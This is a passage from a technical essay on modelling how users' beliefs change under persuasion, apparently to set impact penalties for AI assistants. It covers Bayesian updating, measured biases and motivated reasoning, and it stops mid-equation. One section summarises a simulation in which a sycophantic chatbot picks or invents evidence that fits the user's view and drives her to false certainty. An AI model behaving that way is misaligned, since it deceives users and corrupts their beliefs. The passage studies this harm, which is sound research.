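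The minimal equation shows how easily this can happen. If a bad argument ($A$ = −0.4) comes from an unknown source ($C$ = 0.2) and the reader's elaboration is $e$ = 0.4, the predicted change is −0.04. An expert source raises $C$ to 0.5. If elaboration stays at 0.4, the predicted change rises to 0.14, which is 0.18 higher than with the unknown source. If expertise also raises elaboration to 0.8, the predicted change falls to −0.22, which is 0.18 lower than with the unknown source. A designer who estimates expertise's effect on elaboration from the same data can therefore fit either result.

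Defenders of the theory answer that the role depends on how much people are already thinking. When elaboration is low, expertise should act as a cue. When elaboration is moderate, expertise should change how much people think, and when it is high, expertise should bias how they interpret arguments. Experimenters can test these predictions if they control elaboration in advance, for instance by distracting some readers or telling others that the issue will affect them, and check that this worked. Without such a check, they can easily choose the role after seeing the result.

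In ordinary use, an assistant has no equivalent of that control. The designer has to infer $e$ from ambiguous signs such as reading time or follow-up questions. A long pause may mean that the user is thinking about the message or that she has stepped away. Before comparing the model with any data on attitudes, the designer should at least fix the rule that links these signs to $e$ and the role that expertise plays at each level of $e$. Even then the predictions may be poor, because according to *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, the effects of message features are unreliable even when researchers specify the conditions under which they should occur.

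## Belief updating by Bayes' rule and the measured departures from it

Kruglanski's unimodel treats arguments and sources alike as evidence, and probability theory has an exact rule for how far evidence should move a belief. Bayes' rule is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

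Here $H$ is the claim and $E$ is the evidence. Multiplying the odds before the evidence (the prior odds) by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it (the posterior odds). The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose the coffee drinker thinks the probability that this coffee is low in acid is 0.5, which is odds of 1. She then tries a home test that comes out positive for 90% of low-acid coffees and 30% of other coffees. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so her odds rise to 3 and her probability to 0.75. The same result would raise a starting probability of 0.10 to 0.25, and one of 0.95 to 0.98.

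Unlike the earlier update rules, Bayes' rule also specifies how far a belief should move. A designer could use it to penalize only the part of a change that the evidence doesn't justify. If the drinker's belief ended at 0.85 after that one test, the excess would be 0.10.

Bayes' rule does not describe how real people respond to repetition, though. If the assistant mentions the same test result again the next morning, the drinker has learned nothing new, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her belief should not change. In experiments, however, repeated statements come to seem truer. A Bayesian user model therefore needs a separate term for repetition, and it has to recognize when a remark is a repeat. Otherwise it could count thirty copies of one sentence as thirty independent pieces of evidence, which would move her from 0.5 to 0.95 even if each had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

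### Evidence from an unreliable source

The drinker will usually hear about a test from the assistant rather than run it herself. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, shows how to handle evidence that arrives through a witness. The probability of a report is the sum of two cases, one in which the evidence exists and the witness reports it, and one in which it doesn't exist and the witness reports it anyway. What matters is how probable a false report is relative to a correct one. Call this ratio $f$. For the home test, the likelihood ratio of the assistant's report is

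$$\frac{0.9 + 0.1f}{0.3 + 0.7f}$$

| $f$ | Likelihood ratio of the report | Belief after the report, from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never reports a positive result falsely) | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 2.46 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| 1 (says the same whatever the result) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 (reports a positive result mostly when there is none) | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Unreliability also limits how far good evidence should shift a belief. When $f$ is below 1, the likelihood ratio of a report can't exceed $1/f$. If an assistant with $f$ = 0.1 describes a perfect laboratory test, the drinker's odds should still rise no more than tenfold.

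She may also be unsure whether the assistant is reliable at all. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modelled this in 2003. In a simple version of their model, the source is reliable with probability $r$ and then tells the truth. Otherwise it asserts the claim with probability $q$ whether or not the claim is true. The likelihood ratio of its assertion is

$$\frac{r + (1-r)\,q}{(1-r)\,q}$$

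With $r$ and $q$ both 0.5, the ratio is 3 again. If $r$ falls to 0.2, the ratio is 1.5 and her belief rises only from 0.5 to 0.60. If $r$ stays at 0.5 but she thinks an unreliable assistant would praise nearly any coffee ($q$ = 0.9), the ratio is 2.1 and her belief rises to 0.68.

In this model, a claim also changes the user's opinion of its source. Suppose $r$ and $q$ are both 0.5 and the assistant makes a claim to which the user had assigned a probability of 0.10. Her belief in the claim rises to 0.25, but her trust, the probability she assigns to the assistant being reliable, drops from 0.50 to 0.17. If she had assigned the claim a probability of 0.90 instead, her trust would have risen to 0.64. A user model of this kind must therefore track trust as a second state variable, and a penalty could also apply to changes in trust.

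Ulrike Hahn and colleagues have applied the Bayesian approach to everyday arguments. They hold that content and source combine by multiplication, so even an excellent argument has no effect if its source is completely unreliable. The minimal equation for the elaboration likelihood model adds the two, so researchers can test one account against the other.

### Comparing the Bayesian model with the elaboration likelihood model

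Madsen and Wong (2023), in *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, tested both models on the same 260 people. Participants read four invented stories, about headphones, hiking shoes, a stock and a bet on a horse. In each, a man urged a woman to choose one of two options. His argument was either strong, citing data, or weak, giving a personal opinion. He was either reliable, meaning well and speaking from long experience, or unreliable, meaning to deceive and quoting someone whose job had little to do with the matter. To vary elaboration, half the participants read about women who knew the field and had a lot at stake, and the other half about women who did not. Participants then judged how likely the woman was to take the advice.

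| Condition | Average change from an assumed starting point of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Strong argument | 0.11 |
| Weak argument | −0.01 |
| Reliable source | 0.26 |
| Unreliable source | −0.17 |
| High elaboration | 0.02 |
| Low elaboration | 0.08 |

The source and the argument both had clear effects, whether or not the women were thinking hard. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that the source would matter mainly for women who weren't thinking hard, and the argument mainly for those who were. A statistical model with source, argument and elaboration explained 56% of the variation in the answers, and the same model without elaboration explained 55%.

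Elaboration did affect how argument quality and source reliability combined. When the woman was thinking hard, a strong argument beat a weak one by 0.19 if the source was reliable and by 0.08 if he was not, roughly as expected if quality and reliability multiply. When she was not thinking hard, there was no sign that the two interacted. Madsen and Wong suggest that it takes effort to work out what a source implies about an argument. If they are right, a Bayesian user model still needs a variable for how much the user is thinking.

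The Bayesian model's predictions rose and fell closely with the answers (Madsen and Wong report an $R^2$ of 0.85, from a rank correlation). But a rank correlation measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. A model whose predicted changes were all half the right size would score just as well, and it would set every penalty at half the right amount. The elaboration likelihood model had no score because it made no numerical predictions.

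The size of the source effect is also open to doubt, because the stories described the source's reliability in two statements and the argument's quality in one, and the detail about expertise came last, where people would remember it best. The negative result for unreliable sources is still informative. A fall from 0.50 to 0.33 implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, as in the last row of the earlier table, so participants expected the woman to take a deceiver's advice as a reason to do the opposite. The simple version of Bovens and Hartmann's model can't produce this, since its likelihood ratio never falls below 1.

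The study's main limit is that participants predicted a fictional woman's choice instead of reporting their own beliefs. The elaboration was also hers, since participants who read that she had little interest in hiking shoes presumably read as attentively as the others. The results therefore show how people think persuasion works, which may differ from how it works on them.

### A rule with two weights

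Economists have mostly studied belief updating in simpler settings, with coloured balls or cards, where Bayes' rule gives a definite right answer. They describe departures from it with a rule that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = a\,\log(\text{prior odds}) + b\,\log(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. If $a$ is below 1, people give too little weight to what they knew beforehand (base-rate neglect). If $b$ is below 1, they treat the evidence as weaker than it is (under-inference).

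Medical tests are the usual illustration of base-rate neglect. If 1% of people have a disease and a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10, a person who tests positive has a 9% chance of having it. Someone with $a$ = 0.5 and $b$ = 1 would say 50%, and someone who ignored the base rate ($a$ = 0) would say 91%. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect* that almost all the evidence comes from problems like this one, with a very low base rate and an accurate test. An estimate of $a$ from such problems may be far too low for ordinary beliefs. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) argues that people can get two different base rates wrong, which a single weight on the prior cannot describe.

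In 2019, the economist Daniel Benjamin reviewed the experiments on inference, including 500 sets of results from 21 papers on evidence that points to one of two possibilities. He concluded that under-inference is by far the more common error, and found that it grows as the evidence gets stronger. However, in all the experiments with a single piece of evidence, that evidence was right at least 60% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 or more.

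### Weak evidence counts for too much

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, studied the weaker evidence this literature had left out. They told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two decks at random, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades. Participants saw one card from the chosen deck and estimated the probability that it came from each deck. The experimenters varied the likelihood ratio from about 1.02 to 20 by changing the mix of suits.

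Almost everyone moved in the right direction, but people reacted too similarly to weak and strong evidence. They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were and the strongest as about two thirds as informative. If $S$ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the average strength that people perceived was close to

$$\hat S = 0.88\,S^{0.76}$$

People over-inferred from evidence with a likelihood ratio below about 1.8 and under-inferred from stronger evidence. Augenblick and colleagues propose that people can tell which hypothesis the evidence favors but have only a rough idea of how strong it is, so their estimates of its strength end up near a middling value. Consistent with this, the pattern was stronger in people who did worse on a short reasoning test and weaker in later rounds, after more practice.

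A follow-up with another 500 people used priors of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. The same pattern appeared, with an exponent of 0.61. The weight on the prior was between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the analysis, so base-rate neglect was far milder than the classic demonstrations would suggest.

The pattern also appears outside card tasks. In a third experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after each shot. They overreacted to shots in the first quarter, which are weak evidence about the result, and underreacted to shots in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and in options on the American stock market moved too much when the outcome was far off, though these prices combine many traders' beliefs with their attitudes to risk.

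Participants in *Fooling Yourself* (2026) overreacted to informative clues and gave their earlier beliefs too little weight. This isn't a counterexample to under-inference, because a clue in that experiment had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, which is below the switching point, where the curve predicts over-inference.

For the home test, with a prior of 0.5 and a likelihood ratio of 3, the fitted curve gives a perceived strength of 0.95 instead of 1.10. The drinker ends at 0.72 rather than 0.75, an error most designers could ignore. The error matters more for weaker evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a remark with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 moves her from 50.0% to 52.4%, but the curve predicts 53.7%. A designer who fitted a constant $b$ to the home test would get 0.86 and predict 52.1%, a little over half the change the curve predicts. Most of an assistant's passing remarks are weak evidence, so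 a constant $b$ would set the penalty too low for the remarks the assistant makes most often. Adding up the curve's predictions over many remarks would probably overshoot, since people in the card experiment reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength.

### When the evidence is an AI's recommendation

A designer would prefer estimates from people who are listening to an AI system. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed each of 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces. Participants gave the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI recommendation ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21") and could then revise their answer. They earned a bonus for accuracy. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the recommendation.

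Fitting Grether's rule, with an extra term for a slight general leaning towards "over 21", gave $a$ = 0.78 and $b$ = 0.51. People therefore gave the AI's advice about half the weight that its accuracy seemed to justify. With $b$ = 0.51, a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the coffee drinker's probability from 0.50 to only 0.64.

Part of this caution may have been reasonable. The AI judged the same photograph the participant had just seen, so its opinion was not independent evidence, and a perfect reasoner would also have discounted it. But the AI was right 76% of the time, while participants' estimates favored the correct answer in 62% of cases before the advice and 66% after it, so most participants would have done better by following the advice.

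The averages hide what people did. In 78.6% of cases they left their answer exactly as it was, and 8.5% of participants never changed an answer. Movement was greatest when the AI contradicted someone who had been nearly certain. Grether's rule predicts the reverse in this region, because a given likelihood ratio barely moves a probability that is close to 0 or 1. Kovach and colleagues found that a simpler rule predicted new data better. If the user's belief is already on the side the AI recommends, it stays put. If not, it moves part of the way to 0.5:

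$$p' = w\,p + (1-w) \times 0.5$$

Their estimate of $w$ is 0.44. The next table compares the two fitted rules' predictions, calculated from each group's average starting belief, with the observed results.

| Starting belief in "over 21" | AI's recommendation | Actual belief afterwards | Grether's rule | Part-way rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | Over 21 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| about 0.45 | Over 21 | about 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
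| 0.976 | Under 21 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

The first row matters most for a penalty. A designer using Grether's rule would expect a contrary recommendation to barely move a confident user and would penalize the system for a change of 0.075, when the average change was nearly four times as large. The part-way rule predicts that row much better, although it predicts too little movement from people who are close to undecided. It also can't move anyone past 0.5, so it is unlikely to suit a long conversation in which the assistant gives reasons.

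Kovach and colleagues told half the participants how accurate the AI was, including how often it was right about each age group. This barely changed how they updated their beliefs. Estimates of the AI's overall accuracy were also similar, averaging 68% with the information and 67% without it. A designer can't assume that a user's likelihood ratio will match a published accuracy figure, even if the user has seen the figure 160 times.

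### The user's prior and the user's likelihoods

In a card experiment, the experimenter sets the prior and the likelihood ratio, but an assistant's designer knows neither. The prior is easier to find because the assistant can ask the user how likely they think a claim is. But it can't ask about every claim that might come up, and asking can itself change how the user responds when the claim is repeated.

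The designer can reduce the problem by measuring the distance in log odds instead of probability. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, a likelihood ratio of 3 adds 1.10 to the log odds whatever the prior was, so the designer doesn't need to know the prior. However, the penalty is then the same for a move from 0.98 to 0.993 as for one from 0.50 to 0.75, though few people would think the two moves equally important.

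When a model applies the rule at every message, a value of $a$ below 1 changes the user's predicted belief even if the messages carry no evidence. Suppose the user gives a claim a probability of 0.10 and the assistant then sends unrelated messages. Their likelihood ratio is 1, so her belief should not move. With $a$ = 0.78, the rule takes her to 0.15 after one message and 0.45 after ten. Even $a$ = 0.98 takes her to 0.23 after thirty. Most of the evidence for base-rate neglect concerns how people use a number that an experimenter has just given them, and it doesn't show that their own convictions weaken with every message they read. A designer would do better to set $a$ to 1 for beliefs that the user already holds.

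The likelihood ratio is harder, because it has to be the user's own. Some forensic scientists want experts to give jurors a likelihood ratio to use in Bayes' rule. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) argues that Bayesian theory doesn't support this, because the ratio depends on the judgments of whoever calculates it. The same problem arises for the designer of an assistant, who may have good reason to assign a ratio of 3 to its remark about acid when a user who suspects a sponsorship deal would assign 1.2.

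Experiments on updating can't easily separate a user's likelihood ratio from her weight $b$. In *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), people's responses implied that they thought other participants' guesses were right 56% or 62% of the time, depending on how well those participants had been paid. These figures assume that people used Bayes' rule. If they gave the guesses too much or too little weight, the same responses would imply different accuracies. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that a person who doesn't fully trust a source's stated accuracy can appear to underreact, overreact or neglect base rates, depending on how she thinks the source actually works. A measured $b$ of 0.51 may therefore reflect only people's trust in one age-guessing program, rather than how they reason in general.

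To predict a change in belief, the designer needs only the product of $b$ and the log likelihood ratio, not each separately. But she has to estimate that product afresh for each kind of statement, and it may also depend on the question. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people underreact to a signal when they infer the state of the world but overreact to it when they forecast what will happen next. The same remark could move the drinker too little on whether the coffee is low in acid and too much on whether it will upset her stomach tomorrow.

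Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a complete Bayesian user model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. In each of 100 rounds, a simulated user states an opinion about a yes-or-no question, and a chatbot replies with a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An impartial chatbot picks its evidence at random and reports it truthfully, while a sycophantic one picks or invents whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated. The user updates by Bayes' rule but assumes every reply is impartial.

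The simulated user became 99% sure of the false answer in half the simulations when the chatbot was always sycophantic, but almost never when it was impartial. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still select which truths to mention. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. She could then detect extreme sycophancy, but a moderately sycophantic chatbot still misled her more often than an impartial one did.

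Chandra and colleagues chose the prior of 0.5 and the likelihood ratio of 1.5 arbitrarily, and report that their qualitative conclusions don't depend much on such choices. The size of a penalty would depend on them. A perfect Bayesian who starts at 0.5 reaches false certainty when replies supporting the false answer outnumber those supporting the true one by 12. With $b$ = 0.51, the difference has to be 23. If the model also applies $a$ = 0.78 in every round, the user's belief in the false answer never rises above 0.72, even if every reply supports it.

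## Motivated reasoning and whether it can be told apart from different priors

The Bayesian rules leave out what a user wants to be true. Suppose the coffee drinker has six cups a day and would rather not believe that coffee harms the heart. She may give a study that finds such harm less weight than a tea-drinking colleague would. If wishes affect updating, the same message can move two people by different amounts or even in opposite directions, and a user model needs a term for those wishes.

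Motivated reasoning is reasoning biased towards a particular conclusion by a person's goals. The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She argued that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can find reasons that seem sound to them. In one of her experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. There was no such difference among men, who were not threatened by the claim.

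Motivated reasoning is easy to confuse with several related terms. Confirmation bias is a tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, or to interpret evidence that way. It doesn't require wanting the belief to be true, since a pessimist can show it about bad news. Biased assimilation means rating evidence as weaker when it contradicts one's view. Despite its name, it concerns how people judge the evidence, not how much the evidence changes their beliefs. Backfire means that a person's belief moves away from the evidence. Dan Kahan, who leads the Cultural Cognition Project, separates confirmation bias from politically motivated reasoning by what determines the likelihood ratio a person assigns to new evidence. In confirmation bias it is her own prior, and in politically motivated reasoning it is her group's position. The two are hard to separate in practice because most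 people already believe what their group believes.

### The two classic studies

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of them in favour of the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. Students on both sides thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted and more convincing, and both sides reported afterwards that their views had become stronger.

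Charles Taber and Milton Lodge brought the idea of motivated reasoning into political science in 2006 with experiments on gun control and affirmative action. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock 2019) describes the experiments in detail. Students rated four arguments for gun control and four against, and gave higher ratings to those on their own side. They spent longer reading the opposing arguments and wrote more objections to them. In a separate task, they could choose which sources to read, such as the National Rifle Association or Citizens Against Handguns, and mostly picked ones they agreed with. Taber and Lodge reported that attitudes were more extreme at the end of that task than at the start.

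Coppock accepts the findings about ratings, objections and choice of sources but not those about polarization. Lord and colleagues asked students how much their views had changed, which is a weak measure, and every student read both studies, so there was no comparison group. Taber and Lodge let students choose what to read. If supporters of gun control mostly read arguments for it and opponents mostly read arguments against it, both groups could have moved towards what they read and ended up further apart.

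### From polarized ratings to motives

The argument that such studies reveal motivated reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People on opposite sides rate the same evidence differently, and each side favours the evidence that supports it.
2. Unbiased people would rate the same evidence alike.
3. So at least one side is biased.
4. The bias comes from wanting one's own side to be right.
5. Biased ratings carry over into beliefs, so shared evidence drives the two sides apart.

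It is well established that people judge information more favourably when it suits their politics. A 2019 meta-analysis by Peter Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants and found an average correlation of about 0.25 for this effect.

Tests for motivated reasoning run into trouble when they assume that unbiased people would rate the same evidence alike. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand object that the usual experiments can't separate political motives from the different prior beliefs that go with them (*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*). Little and Nunnari (2025) trace the problem back to at least 1993 and state it formally in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* Someone who thinks a claim is probable because she wants it to be true responds to new evidence much like someone who thinks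 it is probable because of what she has seen.

A calculation with two people shows how this happens. The coffee drinker gives "coffee harms the heart" a probability of 0.20, because she and her parents, who drink as much coffee as she does, have healthy hearts. Her colleague gives it 0.80. Both apply Bovens and Hartmann's model of an unreliable source, giving each study a 0.5 chance of being sound and assuming that an unsound one reports harm half the time. One study then finds harm and an independent one finds none.

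| | Coffee drinker | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in harm beforehand | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Probability that the study finding harm is sound | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Probability that the study finding no harm is sound | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Belief after the study finding harm | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Belief after both studies | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Each of them thinks the study that supports their view is about twice as likely to be sound, just as the students did. Yet wishes play no part in this calculation, and both follow Bayes' rule exactly. It is sensible to distrust a study that contradicts what you have good reason to believe. Coppock gives a more extreme example in which climate sceptics judge a study to have a 51% chance of being high quality if it finds that climate change is a hoax and a 0.05% chance if it finds that climate change is real. These sceptics reason validly from starting beliefs that are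 badly wrong.

In the example, both people move in the same direction after each study. If they trust the source differently, they can move in opposite directions, so backfire can occur without a motive. Suppose the coffee drinker learns that a tea company paid for the study finding harm, and she thinks the company is twice as likely to publish such a finding when it is false than when it is true. Her likelihood ratio is now 0.5, and her belief falls from 0.20 to 0.11 while her colleague's rises.

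A motivated reasoner can produce the same numbers. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, adds a term for motives to Bayes' rule:

$$\text{logit}\,P(H \mid E) = \text{logit}\,P(H) + \log L + \varphi\,m$$

Here the logit is the logarithm of the odds, $L$ is the likelihood ratio, $m$ measures how much the person wants to believe $H$ after seeing $E$, and $\varphi$ is her susceptibility to such wishes. When $\varphi = 0$, the equation is Bayes' rule. In terms of odds, the motive multiplies the likelihood ratio by $M = e^{\varphi m}$. If the coffee drinker trusts the study ($L = 3$) but her wishes give $M = 1/6$, the product is 0.5 and her belief again falls to 0.11. Her beliefs before and after this study are therefore not enough to determine which explanation is right.

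The designer can predict her response to that one study without knowing which explanation is right, but the explanations make different predictions when the source changes. If the same finding comes from a hospital she trusts, the distrust explanation predicts that her belief will rise to 0.43, while the wishful thinking explanation predicts 0.11 again. The difference also matters when the designer penalizes changes that the evidence doesn't justify, because discounting a study by a tea company may be justified, whereas discounting one because its finding is unwelcome is not.

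Asking people whom they trust doesn't show whether they have different priors or are reasoning from motives, because their trust may depend on what they want to believe. Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, models someone who wants to think well of a politician and so comes to doubt the newspapers that criticize the politician. Kunda conceded at the start of her 1990 paper that critics could explain all the supposed evidence for motivated reasoning without appealing to motives. Coppock goes further and points out that either theory can fit any pattern of updating unless researchers restrict the likelihood ratios or motives that people may have.

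### Do people move away from unwelcome evidence?

Whatever the cause, an impact penalty depends on whether opposed groups move apart. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published the best-known evidence for backfire, in which conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it did. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 political topics, choosing issues on which backfire seemed likely. None of the corrections caused backfire in their five experiments with more than 10,100 people.

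Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock tested arguments and evidence as well as corrections in three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. One used a nationally representative sample. The death penalty experiment repeated Lord and colleagues' study but randomly varied which mix of findings people read. Guess and Coppock found no backfire in any experiment, and people generally moved in the direction of the information, including those who initially disagreed with it.

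Taber and Lodge's result has a similar flaw. A later experiment by David Redlawsk and colleagues partly fixed it by randomly varying how much unwelcome information people saw. According to Coppock, small amounts had little effect, and larger amounts moved people's views in the direction the information supported. Redlawsk and colleagues described this as a tipping point at which motivated reasoners give in. Coppock thinks a simpler explanation is that more evidence has more effect.

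Coppock claims that persuasive information moves people in the same direction and by about the same amount, whatever their starting point. This is a stronger claim than the absence of backfire. In one experiment, some participants read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul arguing for a flat tax, and others read nothing. Without the article, Democrats and Republicans differed by more than a point on a seven-point scale in an online sample of about 1,000 people, and by around 2.5 points in a sample of policy professionals. The article raised support by half a point to a full point in both parties and both samples.

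Most effects in Coppock's experiments are smaller than that, about 5 percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation. Between a third and a half of the effect remains after ten days. Different groups do not respond identically, and a large enough experiment can distinguish a 3-point change from a 5-point one, but Coppock argues that such differences rarely matter politically.

The finding has limits. Coppock studied arguments and evidence, but expects that learning which group supports a policy can push that group's opponents away from it. Long-term trends don't always run in parallel either. Support for same-sex marriage rose in all 19 demographic groups that one polling organization followed from 2001 to 2017, but Democrats and Republicans have moved apart on abortion since the 1980s. They may have responded differently to the same arguments, heard different arguments or changed parties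 because of their views.

Strong evidence can also move people who have a clear reason to resist it. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, studied the scandal over parties that British government staff held during Covid restrictions. A video came out unexpectedly during a nationally representative survey, and afterward even supporters of the governing party rated the government lower.

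These studies are strong evidence against backfire as a default, but they don't rule out motivated reasoning. Suppose an argument should have a likelihood ratio of 3 for everyone, but an opponent's wishes lead her to treat it as 2.5. She will still move towards the argument, only slightly less than she should, and most experiments would not detect the difference.

### Messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing

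Thaler designed an experiment to isolate motive by giving participants no evidence for the judgment they had to make. Participants first guessed the answer to a factual question, choosing a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. One question asked for the US murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, and Republicans would presumably prefer a higher answer than Democrats would. Participants were then told in a message that the answer was above or below their guess. They judged whether the message came from "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong.

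Since a participant has said that "above" and "below" are equally likely, neither message gives a Bayesian any reason to trust the source more. This holds whatever her prior is, and even if she underweights her prior or the evidence. But someone who wants the murder rate to be high will find "above" more believable.

Of the participants who passed the attention checks, 897 preferred one party. They judged messages that favoured their own party to be 9.1 percentage points (standard error 0.6) more likely to be true than messages that favoured the other party. The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was larger for stronger partisans. Trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between.

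Participants also trusted false messages about politics 6 points more than true ones. They didn't do this on neutral topics. Their first guesses about politics were often wrong in the direction that suited them, and false messages pointed further in that direction. When Thaler asked half the participants for a second guess, they followed messages favouring their party more often, and the difference in trust accounted for this.

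Other explanations are possible, but none fits especially well. Participants might have given answers that made their party look good without believing them, but then their first guesses would already have been partisan, and they would have had no reason to revise them further. The second screen might instead have made them think harder and recall more facts that suited their party, but they spent the same time, about 15 seconds, on welcome and unwelcome messages.

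A preregistered replication a year later, with 982 partisans, found a smaller effect. The gap was 7.1 points on questions with the original wording and 3.5 points on new or reworded ones. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a topic a designer has not tested, because researchers tend to keep questions that worked the first time.

Little and Nunnari wanted a test that used ordinary political information. They started from the fact that the order in which a Bayesian learns two facts doesn't affect her final belief. But if a motive changes how she takes in later facts, she should reach a different final belief when she acquires the motive first.

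In the first preregistered study, 1,500 Americans judged six real ballot proposals. For each one, they saw a reason for or against it and a list of politicians who supported and opposed it, with the reason and the list shown in random order. An endorsement from a participant's own party raised support by about 12 points compared with one from the other party, and a reason in favour raised it by about 5 compared with a reason against. People also rated reasons that matched their own opinions as more persuasive. These results look like motivated reasoning, but the order made no detectable difference. The extra effect of seeing the list first was −0.8 points, and the data rule out anything much above 1 point.

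In the second study, also with 1,500 people, participants had to write an argument for or against a proposal. Among those who learned their side after reading the information, people arguing for the proposal ended up 7.1 points more supportive than people arguing against it. Learning their side beforehand widened the gap by another 4.7 points. Little and Nunnari conclude that having to argue may trigger motivated reasoning more than party loyalty does. They found only weak evidence about the mechanism, since people who knew their side in advance were not significantly better at remembering the facts that supported it.

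The null result in the first study doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because the proposals had support in both parties and probably mattered less to people than guns or immigration. As Little and Nunnari note, the method also can't detect wishes that affect only a person's prior, and hardly any method could. Such wishes do less harm over time, because people who respond normally to evidence will eventually agree if they see enough of it.

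### Numeracy and optimism

Kahan and colleagues reported a more worrying result from an experiment with about 1,100 US adults. Participants saw a small table of invented results and had to compare proportions to interpret it correctly. Some were told the results were about a skin cream, and others that they were about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People with better number skills were more likely to interpret the skin cream results correctly. With the handgun ban, those skills helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate Democrats and Republicans disagreed the most.

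For a user model, this would mean that a more able user needs a larger term for motivated reasoning. Later studies don't support that. In a preregistered 2021 replication, Emil Persson and colleagues did not find the extra bias among numerate people. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. *Bayesian or biased?*, by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, compared people's political beliefs with what Bayes' rule implied and found that more analytic thinkers came closer to the rule.

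The question isn't fully settled. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) found that cognitive ability generally helped people judge news correctly, including news that contradicted their views, but sometimes increased motivated reasoning on more complex topics. Other differences between people seem to matter little. Thaler found that age, sex, income and education made little difference after he accounted for party. Guay and Johnston (2022), whose work Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues re-examined for the Institute for Replication, found little evidence that conservatives are more prone to motivated reasoning than liberals.

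Motives need not be political. Tali Sharot and colleagues reported in 2011 that people update more on good news about their own future than on bad news. Participants estimated their chance of suffering misfortunes such as burglary or cancer, saw how common each was, and then estimated again. They changed their estimates more when the rate they saw was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher.

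Punit Shah and colleagues replied in 2016 that the method can make an unbiased person look optimistic. Suppose a woman's healthy habits halve her odds of an illness that affects 20% of people. If she thought it affected 30%, learning the true rate lowers her estimate of her own risk from 17.6% to 11.1%, a drop of 6.5 points. If she thought it affected 10%, her estimate rises from 5.3% to 11.1%, an increase of 5.8 points. She was wrong about the rate by 10 points and used Bayes' rule in both cases, yet she seems to respond more to the good news. Shah and colleagues analysed five experiments of their own with several methods and found no evidence of optimistic updating.

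Neil Garrett and Sharot answered in 2017 with three further tests in which the bias still appeared. But in 2022 Jason Burton and colleagues, including some of the original critics, found the same asymmetry with events that were neither good nor bad, which a wish for good news can't explain. Results are also mixed in experiments that tell people how they did on a test or investment. Thaler lists three that found more updating on good news and five that did not.

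In their history of research on bias, Hahn and Harris (2014) emphasize that measuring bias requires a model of what an unbiased person would do. The experiments on optimism often lacked one, so they are a poor basis for a parameter in a user model.

### A rule that polarizes and one that does not

Most theories of motivated reasoning exist only in words, as Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, points out before offering a computational model. Sarah Dean and Jamie Morgenstern published an equation for recommender systems in 2022, which builds on earlier models of biased assimilation:

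$$x_{t+1} \propto x_t + \eta\,(x_t \cdot v_t)\,v_t$$

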